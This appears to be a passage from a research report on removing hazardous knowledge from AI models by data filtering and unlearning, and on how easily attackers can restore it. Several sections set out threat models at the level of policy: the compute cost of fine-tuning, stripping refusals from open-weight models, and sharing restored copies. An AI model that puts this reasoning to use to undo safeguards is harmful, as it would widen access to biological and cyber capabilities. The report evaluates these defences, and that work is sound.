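Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tested this idea on algorithms. Algorithms suit the experiment well because they follow from logic alone and a computer can check them by running them. Each model unlearned one algorithm at a time, not the whole forget-closure, so it kept related algorithms. A model that lost Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest routes through a network, still had Prim's, which works in much the same way but finds the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all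 the points.

### How the models unlearned an algorithm

The study used three open-weight models: Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Gemma-4-12B. The last two write out long reasoning before they answer. Unlearning began with fine-tuning on about 3,000 examples in which the model responded to questions about the algorithm as if it had never heard of it.

Reinforcement learning followed. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 40 to 60 questions about the algorithm, and a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, graded them. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it was readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm, and 0 otherwise. Training then made each answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

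$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \varepsilon}$$

Here $r_j$ is the reward of answer $j$, $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If 4 of the 16 answers reveal nothing, their advantage is about 1.7 and that of the other 12 is about −0.6, so training makes answers like those four more likely. If all 16 reveal the algorithm, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the rewards, which the initial fine-tuning was meant to prevent.

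On about 50 test questions per algorithm, the three models then revealed no knowledge of it in 90% to 96% of cases on average.

Zhao and colleagues tested for reinvention with programming problems that required the missing algorithm, setting time limits short enough to rule out slower methods. The model could run code and submit a solution up to 20 times. After each failure, the same unlearned model acted as a critic and diagnosed the error. For each algorithm, the researchers used eight versions of the problem and ran 128 attempts at each hint level. They also read every program that passed to check that it used the algorithm or an equivalent.

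### What the models found again

These are the average success rates across the 20 algorithms:

| Model | Before unlearning, no hint | After unlearning, no hint | After, general hint | After, step-by-step hint | Algorithms found at least once without hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.7% | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% | 10 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 38.0% | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% | 6 |
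| Gemma-4-12B | 80.3% | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% | 11 |

Recovery rates differed widely between algorithms. Without hints, the two reasoning models recovered Kadane's algorithm, which finds the stretch of a list with the largest sum, in at least 96% of attempts. No model ever recovered the Boyer-Moore majority vote, although it takes only a few lines of code. It finds the item that makes up more than half of a list by keeping one candidate and a counter. The counter rises when the next item matches the candidate and falls when it doesn't, and when it reaches zero the next item becomes the candidate. Gemma submitted one program that passed the automatic tests, but it checked only a fixed sample of items and would have failed on some lists, so the researchers rejected it.

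Models also had more trouble recovering harder algorithms. Zhao and colleagues looked up difficulty ratings for 18 of the algorithms on Luogu, a competitive programming site. At least one model recovered 11 of the 12 easier ones, and none recovered any of the six harder ones. A few failures had nothing to do with unlearning. Even before unlearning, Qwen3-4B-Thinking could not produce Strassen's method for multiplying matrices without a hint.

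Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeeded more often with feedback from a critic, but it didn't find more algorithms. It succeeded in 20.5% of attempts with no critic, 30.1% when it critiqued itself and 36.6% with DeepSeek as critic, and it found 10 of the 20 algorithms in each case. Without a critic, its later attempts grew shorter and it sometimes gave up. Feedback seems to have helped the model finish an approach it had already found, and seldom to have led it to a different one.

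The step-by-step hints described the whole algorithm in words, so the last set of success rates measures in-context recovery rather than reinvention. The general hints only pointed to an approach, but sometimes that was enough. One such hint raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's success rate with the Bellman-Ford algorithm, another method for shortest routes, from 0% to 83.6%. A user who already has a rough idea of the right approach may therefore succeed much more often than the no-hint figures suggest.

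### Do the figures set an upper limit?

Zhao and colleagues treat the no-hint success rate as an approximate upper bound on a model's ability to reinvent the algorithm. An unlearned model can succeed by working out the algorithm or by using any surviving memory of it. A model that had never seen the algorithm could only work it out, so if it reasoned equally well, it should succeed no more often than the unlearned model.

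Some memory clearly survived. All three models unlearned Dijkstra's algorithm least well. On the test questions, about a quarter of the answers from Gemma and Qwen3-4B-Thinking still revealed it. These two models solved 88% and 56% of the Dijkstra problems, probably in some cases by recalling the algorithm rather than reinventing it.

The bound also assumes that unlearning did not harm the model's ability to invent, and there are reasons to doubt this. Under the grading instructions for Dijkstra's algorithm, an answer got no credit if it correctly stated the central idea, even as a fresh derivation, so training penalised what the model was later tested on. Unlearning also did some general damage, lowering Gemma's score on AIME25, a mathematics competition, from 82.2% to an average of 68.0%.

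Zhao and colleagues kept the programming problems out of the unlearning data to limit this effect, and they note that the models did well with detailed hints. But success with detailed hints shows only that a model can still write the program, not that it is as likely to think of the idea as a model that never went through unlearning. The figures could therefore be too high because of leftover memory or too low because of the unlearning. Training a model from scratch without the algorithm would settle the matter, but Zhao and colleagues considered this too expensive.

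For a safeguard, whether a model remembers a method or reinvents it matters little compared with whether the user can recognise a correct answer. Anyone can run a sorting program and see whether the list is sorted, so one success in 128 attempts is enough. If checking an answer takes weeks in a laboratory, a 1% success rate is much less useful.

The models were also small, and nobody has repeated the experiment on today's strongest models, which reason far better. Before unlearning, Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved about twice as many of the problems as Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has the same number of parameters but doesn't write long reasoning first. After unlearning, the Thinking model kept 37% of its original success rate, compared with 17% for the Instruct model and 44% for Gemma. The two models that reason at length kept more, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

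### When reasoning is a way of remembering

A model that reaches the right method after several pages of reasoning may have reminded itself of the method rather than invented it. Many documents give an algorithm's name alongside its steps, so once the model has written the name, it is much more likely to write the steps.

Zhao and colleagues measured this effect in the original models, without unlearning anything. They blocked each model from producing the tokens that begin the names of the algorithm and related algorithms. This did not change the weights, so all the knowledge remained.

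| Model | Names allowed | Names blocked | Algorithms found at least once with names blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.7% | 57.9% | 16 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 80.3% | 48.9% | 18 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 93.8% | 75.9% | 20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98.6% | 77.8% | 20 |

Success fell by 23 percentage points on average, partly because the blocked tokens also occur in ordinary reasoning. Scores also fell by 3.7 points on a general coding test and by 6.0 points on AIME25.

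The models' written reasoning shows how the cue works. On one problem, Qwen3-4B-Thinking noted the required efficiency and concluded that the algorithm was probably Dijkstra's. When the researchers blocked the name, it wrote "Dijsktra" and "DJikstra", and they had to block those too. It then described the procedure without a name and still solved the problem. Another problem called for the Stoer-Wagner algorithm, which finds the links with the lowest total weight whose removal splits a network in two. The model wrote a correct program when it could use the name, but when the name was blocked, it only looked for the single point whose links had the lowest total weight, which is a different and easier problem.

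The larger models still found every algorithm at least once with the names blocked, even though they had only 32 attempts at each instead of 128. They seem to have more ways to reach the same knowledge.

In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues restate landmark discoveries as puzzles without names or technical terms and ask models to reconstruct the solutions. This removes one cue, but a model can still recognise the puzzle and supply the name itself, as Qwen did from an efficiency requirement alone.

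Long reasoning is a bigger threat to unlearning than to data filtering, because it may help an unlearned model recall a fact that it would not give in a short answer. A model that never saw the fact has to derive it.

### Models trained only on old text

A model trained only on text from before a discovery, which amounts to filtering the data by date, offers a cleaner test because it has no memory of the discovery to suppress. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Several teams have built such models, but the models have rediscovered little so far.

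The most direct attempt is GPT-1900, also called Machina Mirabilis, by the independent researcher Michael Hla. According to its model card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, it has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text. Hla then trained it further on physics texts, and after that with reinforcement learning on observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal.

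*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on a report in *Nature*, says that GPT-1900 once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which comes close to the idea of light quanta. But it usually failed, and mostly imitated the language of old physics books without connecting the phenomena. Hla's prompts also gave it a lot of help. They described the crucial observations, and knowing which observations matter is a large part of such a discovery. They even included the elevator thought experiment that led Einstein towards general relativity.

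Modern ideas may also have contributed to GPT-1900's near miss. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) note in *A Language Model from 1913* that the model learned to follow instructions from answers written by modern language models, which could have passed on such ideas.

The largest of these models is talkie, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) suggest testing whether it can arrive at later inventions such as the helicopter or photocopying, but they report no results. They did test whether models trained on text this old could write programs in Python, a language that appeared decades later. The prompt contained example programs, and each model had 100 tries at each problem. The models solved a few problems, always with one simple line or a small change to an example. Given a function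 that shifts every letter five places forward, talkie wrote the one that shifts them back by changing a plus sign to a minus sign, which is a sensible inference from the example but far from inventing a method.

Some later text also leaked into talkie's training data. When asked about 1936, an earlier version named Franklin Roosevelt as president and listed New Deal laws. The larger version can also give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Willison (2026) adds in *Introducing talkie* that the chat version could have picked up modern knowledge from the Claude models that helped to train it.

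Luo and colleagues built their own model, with 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913, and concentrated on measuring such leaks. They asked it and other historical models about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. The table gives the share of events about which each model's chat version supplied correct information that wasn't in the question:

| Model | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
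|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| 1913 model | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |

The test found little leakage, but it can miss many leaks, because a model that recalls only a fifth of the events it was supposed to learn will also fail to recall most of what leaked in. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in their model, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to long-running serials that the library catalogue dated by their first year. Filtering by date should be easier than filtering by hazardous subject, since nearly every publication has a date, yet this filter let through text from half a century after the cutoff.

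These models are also weak. On a test of easy school science, the 1913 model scored 43.3% and talkie 55.8%, while Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scored 77.4%. A model that does poorly on school science was unlikely to discover general relativity, so developers can learn almost nothing from its failure about a strong model with a gap in its training data.

### Results that nobody had written down

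More capable systems offer better evidence, because they have produced results that were in nobody's training data. 张 reports that in May 2026 an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, regards this as real conceptual progress. He thinks the system did more than a brute-force search and introduced some small new abstractions, although it still combined ideas already in the mathematical literature.

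A model can't have remembered an answer that nobody had found. Anthropic (2026) describes such a case from physics. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro simplified a set of expressions, found a pattern in the simplest cases and conjectured a formula for all of them. Another version of GPT-5.2 independently derived the same formula and proved it after about 12 hours of reasoning. Physicists chose the problem, set up the framework and checked the result.

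These results go far beyond those of the algorithm study and make it unsafe to assume that a strong model can't rebuild a missing piece of theory. But the models could draw on all the published mathematics and physics around the problem. A developer who filters out a hazardous subject also removes much of the surrounding literature, and nobody has shown how well a model trained without that literature could reconstruct the subject by reasoning.

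### What reasoning can't supply

A result is derivable if it follows from things the model already knows. The answer to Erdős's conjecture, the physics formula, and the 20 algorithms are all derivable. With enough skill and time, a model can work out such a result without new information about the world, so removing it protects only to the extent that the result is hard to derive.

Other facts are experimental, meaning that everything the model knows is compatible with several answers. Suppose a filtered model lacks a bread recipe that depends on four choices, such as the type of yeast and the oven temperature, and general knowledge of baking narrows each choice to ten options. Reasoning alone cannot identify the right combination. If a baker can test each choice separately, finding all four takes 22 trials on average. If the finished loaf shows only whether all four choices are right, there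 are $10^4 = 10{,}000$ combinations, and the search takes about 5,000 trials on average.

Better reasoning can still reduce the number of trials needed. If the model could narrow each choice to three options, only 81 combinations would remain. It could also suggest ways to test one choice at a time. So a strong model can make experimental knowledge easier to recover, even though it can't recover it by reasoning alone. In software, a model can run many of the trials itself, but in biology someone needs a laboratory, materials and time.

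Having the data doesn't guarantee that a model will find the rule behind them. 张 reports an experiment in which Mullainathan and colleagues trained an orbital mechanics model on data from many simulated planetary systems, all of which obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something from the data, but when the researchers looked for the law it had found, they got a different, incorrect law for each system.

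Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that a discovery such as general relativity needs abduction, which proposes a new explanation when there is little data, in addition to deduction and induction. Deduction applies a known rule to a case, and induction infers a rule from many cases. According to Zahavy, a language model could plausibly work out the consequences of Einstein's premises but is "structurally incapable" of forming them. That is a strong claim for a position paper, and it fits poorly with the new abstractions that Mullainathan, who is otherwise sceptical, saw in the work on Erdős's conjecture.

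Even if Zahavy is right about Einstein, someone trying to recover removed knowledge has an easier task. Einstein had to decide which puzzles deserved an explanation, without knowing that a better theory existed. A person who asks a filtered model for a known method can state the goal, knows that others have reached it, and may know roughly how. In the algorithm study, a general hint about the method let each of the three models find three more algorithms.

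## How far can developers rely on knowledge removal as a safeguard?

Developers can rely on data filtering to hinder people who lack the skill or training text to restore the removed knowledge, but not to stop a capable group that has the model's weights. Unlearning gives even less protection against such a group. A long fine-tuning run to restore knowledge in a small filtered model costs about $50 in computing, while good training text and expert checking can cost far more. Few developers publish enough about their filters for outsiders to judge how much protection the filters give.

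### The price of a fine-tuning run

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on papers from WMDP's biology forget set for about 17 hours on two H200 AI chips. Maiwald and colleagues take this as the total time for four runs, which gives 34 chip-hours, or 8.5 per run. They estimate that a run that adjusts all the weights takes close to 10 chip-hours, which costs about $50 at $5 per chip-hour.

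The 17 hours could also refer to a single run, which would then cost $170. A rough calculation favours the lower figure. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, so a run on 305 million tokens needs

$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^9) \times (305 \times 10^6) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{19}$$

operations. In pricing their own protein experiments, where recovery cost at most $79, Maiwald and colleagues assumed that a comparable chip performs about $1.2 \times 10^{18}$ operations an hour. At that speed, the run takes between 10 and 11 hours.

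Larger models cost more to fine-tune. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the open-weight model Beam has 501.3 billion parameters but uses 23.4 billion of them for any one token. Fine-tuning it on the same text would take about 3.4 times as much arithmetic and cost about $170. Memory is the harder limit, because adjusting all the weights with a common training algorithm takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 8,000 gigabytes, which would fill 57 H200s. Renting 64 of them for a day would cost $7,680. A hobbyist would struggle with such a setup, but a university laboratory could afford it. LoRA needs much less memory.

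Spending $50 on fine-tuning does not guarantee full recovery. After runs of this length, the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* still trailed a baseline given the same fine-tuning, though the October 2026 reanalysis disputes how much of that gap the filter caused.

### What the price leaves out

Maiwald and colleagues note that their estimate assumes access to a suitable dataset and someone who can fine-tune a language model. The dataset may be the main obstacle. WMDP cost $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues infer from this that good fine-tuning data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert time.

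That comparison could overstate or understate the effort an attacker would need. Much of the work on WMDP went into writing and checking test questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and its biology forget set consists of published papers. But the WMDP team deliberately left out the most sensitive material. An attacker collecting that material would have to know what to look for, and some of it may never have been published.

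Skill matters less than it did because coding agents can now set up and monitor training runs, and a long run takes hardly more skill than a short one. Failed attempts are also affordable, since 20 runs at $50 each cost $1,000.

Checking the answers is harder. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss, an open-weight model from their employer, OpenAI, to be as capable as possible in biology. They trained it to find errors that another model had planted in laboratory protocols, but it still did worse at this than human experts. A user who can't spot such errors has to either pay someone who can or discover them by running the protocol.

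Suppose a group pays $30,000 for text, makes 20 fine-tuning runs and pays a specialist $800 after each run to check the model's answers. The total is

$$30{,}000 + 20 \times (50 + 800) = 47{,}000$$

dollars, of which computing accounts for $1,000, or about 2%. Only the price of a run comes from an experiment, and the other amounts are invented. But the example shows why the price of chips is a poor guide to the protection filtering gives. If chips became ten times as expensive, the total would rise by $9,000. If the text became twice as expensive, it would rise by $30,000.

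### Novices, skilled groups and states

Filtering is most effective against novices. Wallace and colleagues note that building some of their fine-tuning datasets probably took more expertise than a novice would have. A novice also can't easily tell whether a model's answers are correct after its hazardous knowledge has been restored.

However, a novice doesn't have to restore the knowledge personally. Wallace and colleagues mention that people have published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models, which have been trained not to refuse requests, and anyone could share a model with restored knowledge in the same way. Even someone who means no harm might do so, such as a virologist who restores a model's knowledge for research and uploads the result for colleagues. Protection against novices may therefore last only until someone more skilled publishes a restored copy.

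The costs above are small for a skilled group. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, the ability to collect data and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars, but without the means to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. For a group with $1 million, $47,000 is less than 5% of the budget. The group could also avoid the cost of recovery by using an unfiltered open-weight model, if an equally capable one is available.

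A state can employ its own biologists, draw on unpublished research and train its own models on whatever text it likes, so removing knowledge from a public model makes little difference to what the state can do.

The value of removal depends on who is likely to cause the harm. OpenAI considers a model high risk in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and filtering hinders novices most. In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to scale up their work. These attackers already have the skill and data to restore the knowledge that filtering removed.

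### Public weights, fine-tuning services and search tools

Developers that publish their models' weights need knowledge removal most, because they have few other safeguards, but removal is also least reliable for them. Data filtering that is adequate at release may become inadequate as chips get cheaper and datasets and training methods improve. Unlearning offers very little protection for published weights, since fine-tuning on harmless text can undo it.

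A company that sells fine-tuning but keeps the weights is in a better position than one that releases them, because it can inspect customers' training data, test each fine-tuned model and refuse to serve one that has regained hazardous knowledge. Filtering works well with inspection because a customer who wants to restore filtered knowledge has to upload text on the subject, which the company may notice. Innocent-looking text may be enough to restore knowledge in an unlearned model, so the company has to rely on tests after fine-tuning.

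Removal also gives such a company a second line of defence when filters on prompts and answers fail, because a model that lacks the knowledge has less to reveal. O'Brien and colleagues add that tampering can provide evidence for a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. If a developer attacks its own model in many ways and still can't bring out an ability, that is good evidence that the model lacks it.

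Search tools weaken this defence. The open-book test showed that a filtered model can use a passage that contains the answer. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to browse the web because earlier work at OpenAI had found that browsing substantially improved results on biology tests. A company that runs the search tool can block sources and monitor what the model retrieves, but someone who runs an open-weight model can connect it to any search tool.

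Filtering can add protection even when a company monitors its model, because monitoring is usually neither perfect nor useless. Perfect monitoring would already stop an unfiltered model from reciting dangerous facts, and useless monitoring would let a filtered model read and use dangerous documents. In practice, a monitor may miss one short question but still detect a long session of searching, reading and calculating. The user of a filtered model needs the longer session, at least for knowledge that no single document explains.

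### What developers say they filter

O'Brien and colleagues say several leading developers, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, have mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data. According to their review, none gave precise details about what it removed, how much, how it did so or how it measured success. Co-author Stella Biderman told Fortune (2025), "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it." Biderman attributed the secrecy to competition and copyright concerns.

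OpenAI removed hazardous biosecurity knowledge from gpt-oss's training data with filters it had developed for GPT-4o. Wallace and colleagues report that it also used only about half as much of several biology datasets. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which has similar general ability but was trained without this reduction. After they trained both models not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, so they concluded that halving the data had no substantial effect.

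This result is weak evidence about thorough filtering. If a fact appears in ten papers, about five remain after the data is halved, and those may be enough for a large model to learn it. The comparison was also between two separately developed models, so it is weaker than a comparison with an unfiltered baseline. Wallace and colleagues found the result hopeful in one respect, because if a model loses little when half the biology text is missing, an attacker may gain little by adding more.

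In Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch on the rest. Compared with unfiltered training, this cut the models' margin over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, while preserving useful abilities. For example, if guessing scores 25% and an unfiltered model scores 40%, a filtered model would score 35%. *Deep Ignorance* brought scores much closer to guessing, but it used much broader filters and a different test.

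Google's open-weight Gemma models come with much less detail about filtering. NVIDIA, which offers Gemma 4 31B on its own platform, lists four criteria for filtering the model's training data: child sexual abuse material, sensitive data, quality and safety. These criteria don't show whether Google removed any biology or chemistry related to weapons.

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of its new open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the company cut hacking data from the training and says the model rivals the top American models at coding. It is hard to make a model good at coding but poor at hacking, because a good programmer understands how software fails, and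 much of that knowledge is useful for breaking into it.

Reflection AI published a long safety chapter with Beam in November 2026. The chapter includes "pretraining data filtering for harmful content" in the company's safety work, but the specific steps it lists are removing duplicates, personal data, and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content. The company postpones detecting individual harms until future models. Beam therefore appears to have learned from whatever pathogen research was in its training data.

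The test results are consistent with that. Reflection AI compared Beam with 12 other open-weight models on multiple-choice tests from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio:

| Test | Beam | Human expert reference | Beam's rank among 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General molecular biology | 48.5% | 33% | 8th |
| Virology | 52.0% | 21.1% | Tied for 3rd |
| Human pathogens | 61.0% | 31% | 1st |

Beam's lead on the last test is tiny (the next model scored 60.7%), and answering questions is not the same as doing laboratory work. Still, a model that was average at general molecular biology did best on the subject a biosecurity filter would target. Reflection AI rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning it does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. It also reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, but refusals are easy to remove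 from an open-weight model. Wallace and colleagues reduced gpt-oss's refusal rate to nearly zero without harming its abilities.

Developers of biological models describe what they filter more clearly, perhaps because public databases already classify sequences by species. Maiwald and colleagues report that the training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA, leaves out viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. The open version of ESM3, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Its developers found that this made it much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but hardly any worse with other proteins. Further training may undo either filter. Maiwald and colleagues cite an experiment in which Black and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on the missing viral genomes and improved some of the abilities the filter was meant to limit.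 Without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the lost ability the fine-tuning restored.

### Testing a model as an attacker would

Developers can learn more by trying to restore a model's dangerous abilities than by testing the model as released. Wallace and colleagues tried this with gpt-oss. They rewarded it for complying with harmful requests and used reinforcement learning with a web browser and public and private biology datasets, including WMDP. The resulting model improved substantially on many biology tests. They compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its high-risk threshold. On OpenAI's own tests, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. On SecureBio's tests, it averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, another open-weight model.

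These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights. The researchers did not give the rival open-weight models the same fine-tuning, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over them. But such a test gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, as O'Brien and colleagues say of their own attacks. It also covers only the methods available at the time, and attackers can try newer ones later because the weights stay public.

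OpenAI asked outsiders to review its plans. METR (2025), an independent evaluator, made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of the most urgent recommendations. For example, OpenAI corrected a test of laboratory protocols that had overestimated performance, and added the training data with planted errors.

OpenAI later released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models fine-tuned from gpt-oss to classify content. Because it had added no biology or cybersecurity data, OpenAI decided that its earlier worst-case test of gpt-oss also covered the new models. That decision is reasonable if filtering had removed the hazardous knowledge or if the test had already brought out most of what was hidden. It would be a poor rule for an unlearned model that nobody had put through such a test, because fine-tuning on harmless data can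 restore unlearned knowledge, an effect called benign relearning.

### What official bodies add

The protein study concludes that filtering "does not by itself constitute a robust safeguard" and that it may be necessary to control access to the models or to the data needed to restore them. This is the researchers' judgement, not government policy, although researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took part in both this study and *Deep Ignorance*.

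Their results give some support to controlling data. When they filtered out only some viral families, the models predicted the others about as well as before, so a model seems to need data on a particular family to learn it well. But most of the relevant protein data is already public, so controls would mainly protect data not yet published. Fine-tuning on permitted proteins also restored part of the lost ability to predict mutations.

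Government testing shows why developers turn to removal. Before Moonshot announced its cuts, US and UK agencies tested the earlier Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations, TechInformed reports. However, on 41 tasks involving flaws in a component of the Chrome browser, the model never gained the ability to run code of its choice, while the most capable models it was compared with did so on 20 tasks on average. NIST, the US standards agency, cautions that its estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability rests on this one set of tasks.

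The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, warns that nobody can roll back all the copies of a released model. A developer can therefore tighten the filter for its next model, but can't apply the new filter to copies people already have.

### Who else loses the knowledge

People who design vaccines, track outbreaks or defend computer networks need much of the same knowledge as attackers, so a filter that removes it makes the model less useful to them too. In the protein study, filtering lowered the largest model's correlation with laboratory measurements of mutations by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. These averages come from just six and nine sets of measurements, respectively. This is probably because the unfiltered model performed best on retroviruses and so had the most to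 lose. The filter would make the model much less useful to a scientist working on HIV, but would do little to prevent its misuse for influenza.

More precise filters would reduce such damage, but their precision may have a limit. Anthropic says that some dual-use abilities (those with both harmful and legitimate uses) might be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. It makes this point in its account of GRAM, an experimental method for building models whose dual-use knowledge can be switched off. The company has not applied GRAM to any Claude model or tested it at the scale of its leading models.

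Developers of closed models can restrict who uses hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards for a model designed for the life sciences. The company has to decide whom to trust, which may favour well-known institutions over small laboratories and scientists in poorer countries.

Developers can't check who is using an open-weight model. Filtered knowledge is easy to recover, which helps attackers but also lets a laboratory with the relevant papers fine-tune the model for its own legitimate work. A filter strong enough to resist a skilled attacker would also seriously hinder an honest scientist with the same skills and data.

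### A strong layer, a delay or false assurance?

Supporters of filtering regard it as one strong safeguard among several. When the University of Oxford publicised *Deep Ignorance*, co-author Stephen Casper called filtering a powerful tool for balancing safety and innovation in open-source AI. *Deep Ignorance* argues for filtering as part of defence in depth, also called the Swiss cheese model, in which every safeguard has holes and harm gets through only where the holes line up. If a prompt filter misses 10% of dangerous requests and the model lacks the knowledge to answer 90% of those, only 1% of dangerous requests succeed.

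The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. This is plausible for a closed model, where a trick that gets past the prompt filter does not give the model the facts it lacks. With open weights, an attacker can switch off the prompt filter, and fine-tuning combined with supplied text defeated every safeguard in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues argue that filtering is a useful component, but that open-weight models may also need monitoring and other measures outside the model.

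A more modest argument for removal is that it delays the spread of dangerous abilities. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are six to twelve months behind the best closed ones in capability. If filtering extends that delay for a dangerous ability, governments and companies have longer to prepare, for instance by patching software or improving the screening of DNA orders. The argument is strongest when they use the time and rival developers filter too. It is weak for an attacker who already has the data, since the longest fine-tuning run in *Deep Ignorance* took less than a day. Stronger models may also shorten the delay by inferring more of the missing knowledge, and agents can help collect text and run the training.

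Public evidence gives some support to the most sceptical view, that announcing a filter can make a release look safer than it is. OpenAI's cut to its biology data had no substantial effect, and the filtering steps Reflection AI described did not target weapons knowledge. According to Rosati and colleagues' theoretical result, even proof of complete removal would not guarantee slow relearning. Comparing a release's risk only with that of existing models can make the problem worse, because once one capable, unfiltered model is public, every later developer can say that releasing another adds little risk.

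*Deep Ignorance* measured a real advantage for filtering over unlearning and circuit breaking, so one weak filter does not show that all filters are weak. Its result with harmless fine-tuning text matters to the many people who adapt models for ordinary work. But developers would be falsely reassured if they assumed that result held for any model size, filter or attacker. A developer could avoid this by publishing how much data it removed, how the model compares with an unfiltered baseline, and how much fine-tuning on the best available text it takes to close the gap. A full baseline may be too expensive for the largest models, but the developer could compare smaller filtered and unfiltered models, and still test the finished model against attacks before releasing it.
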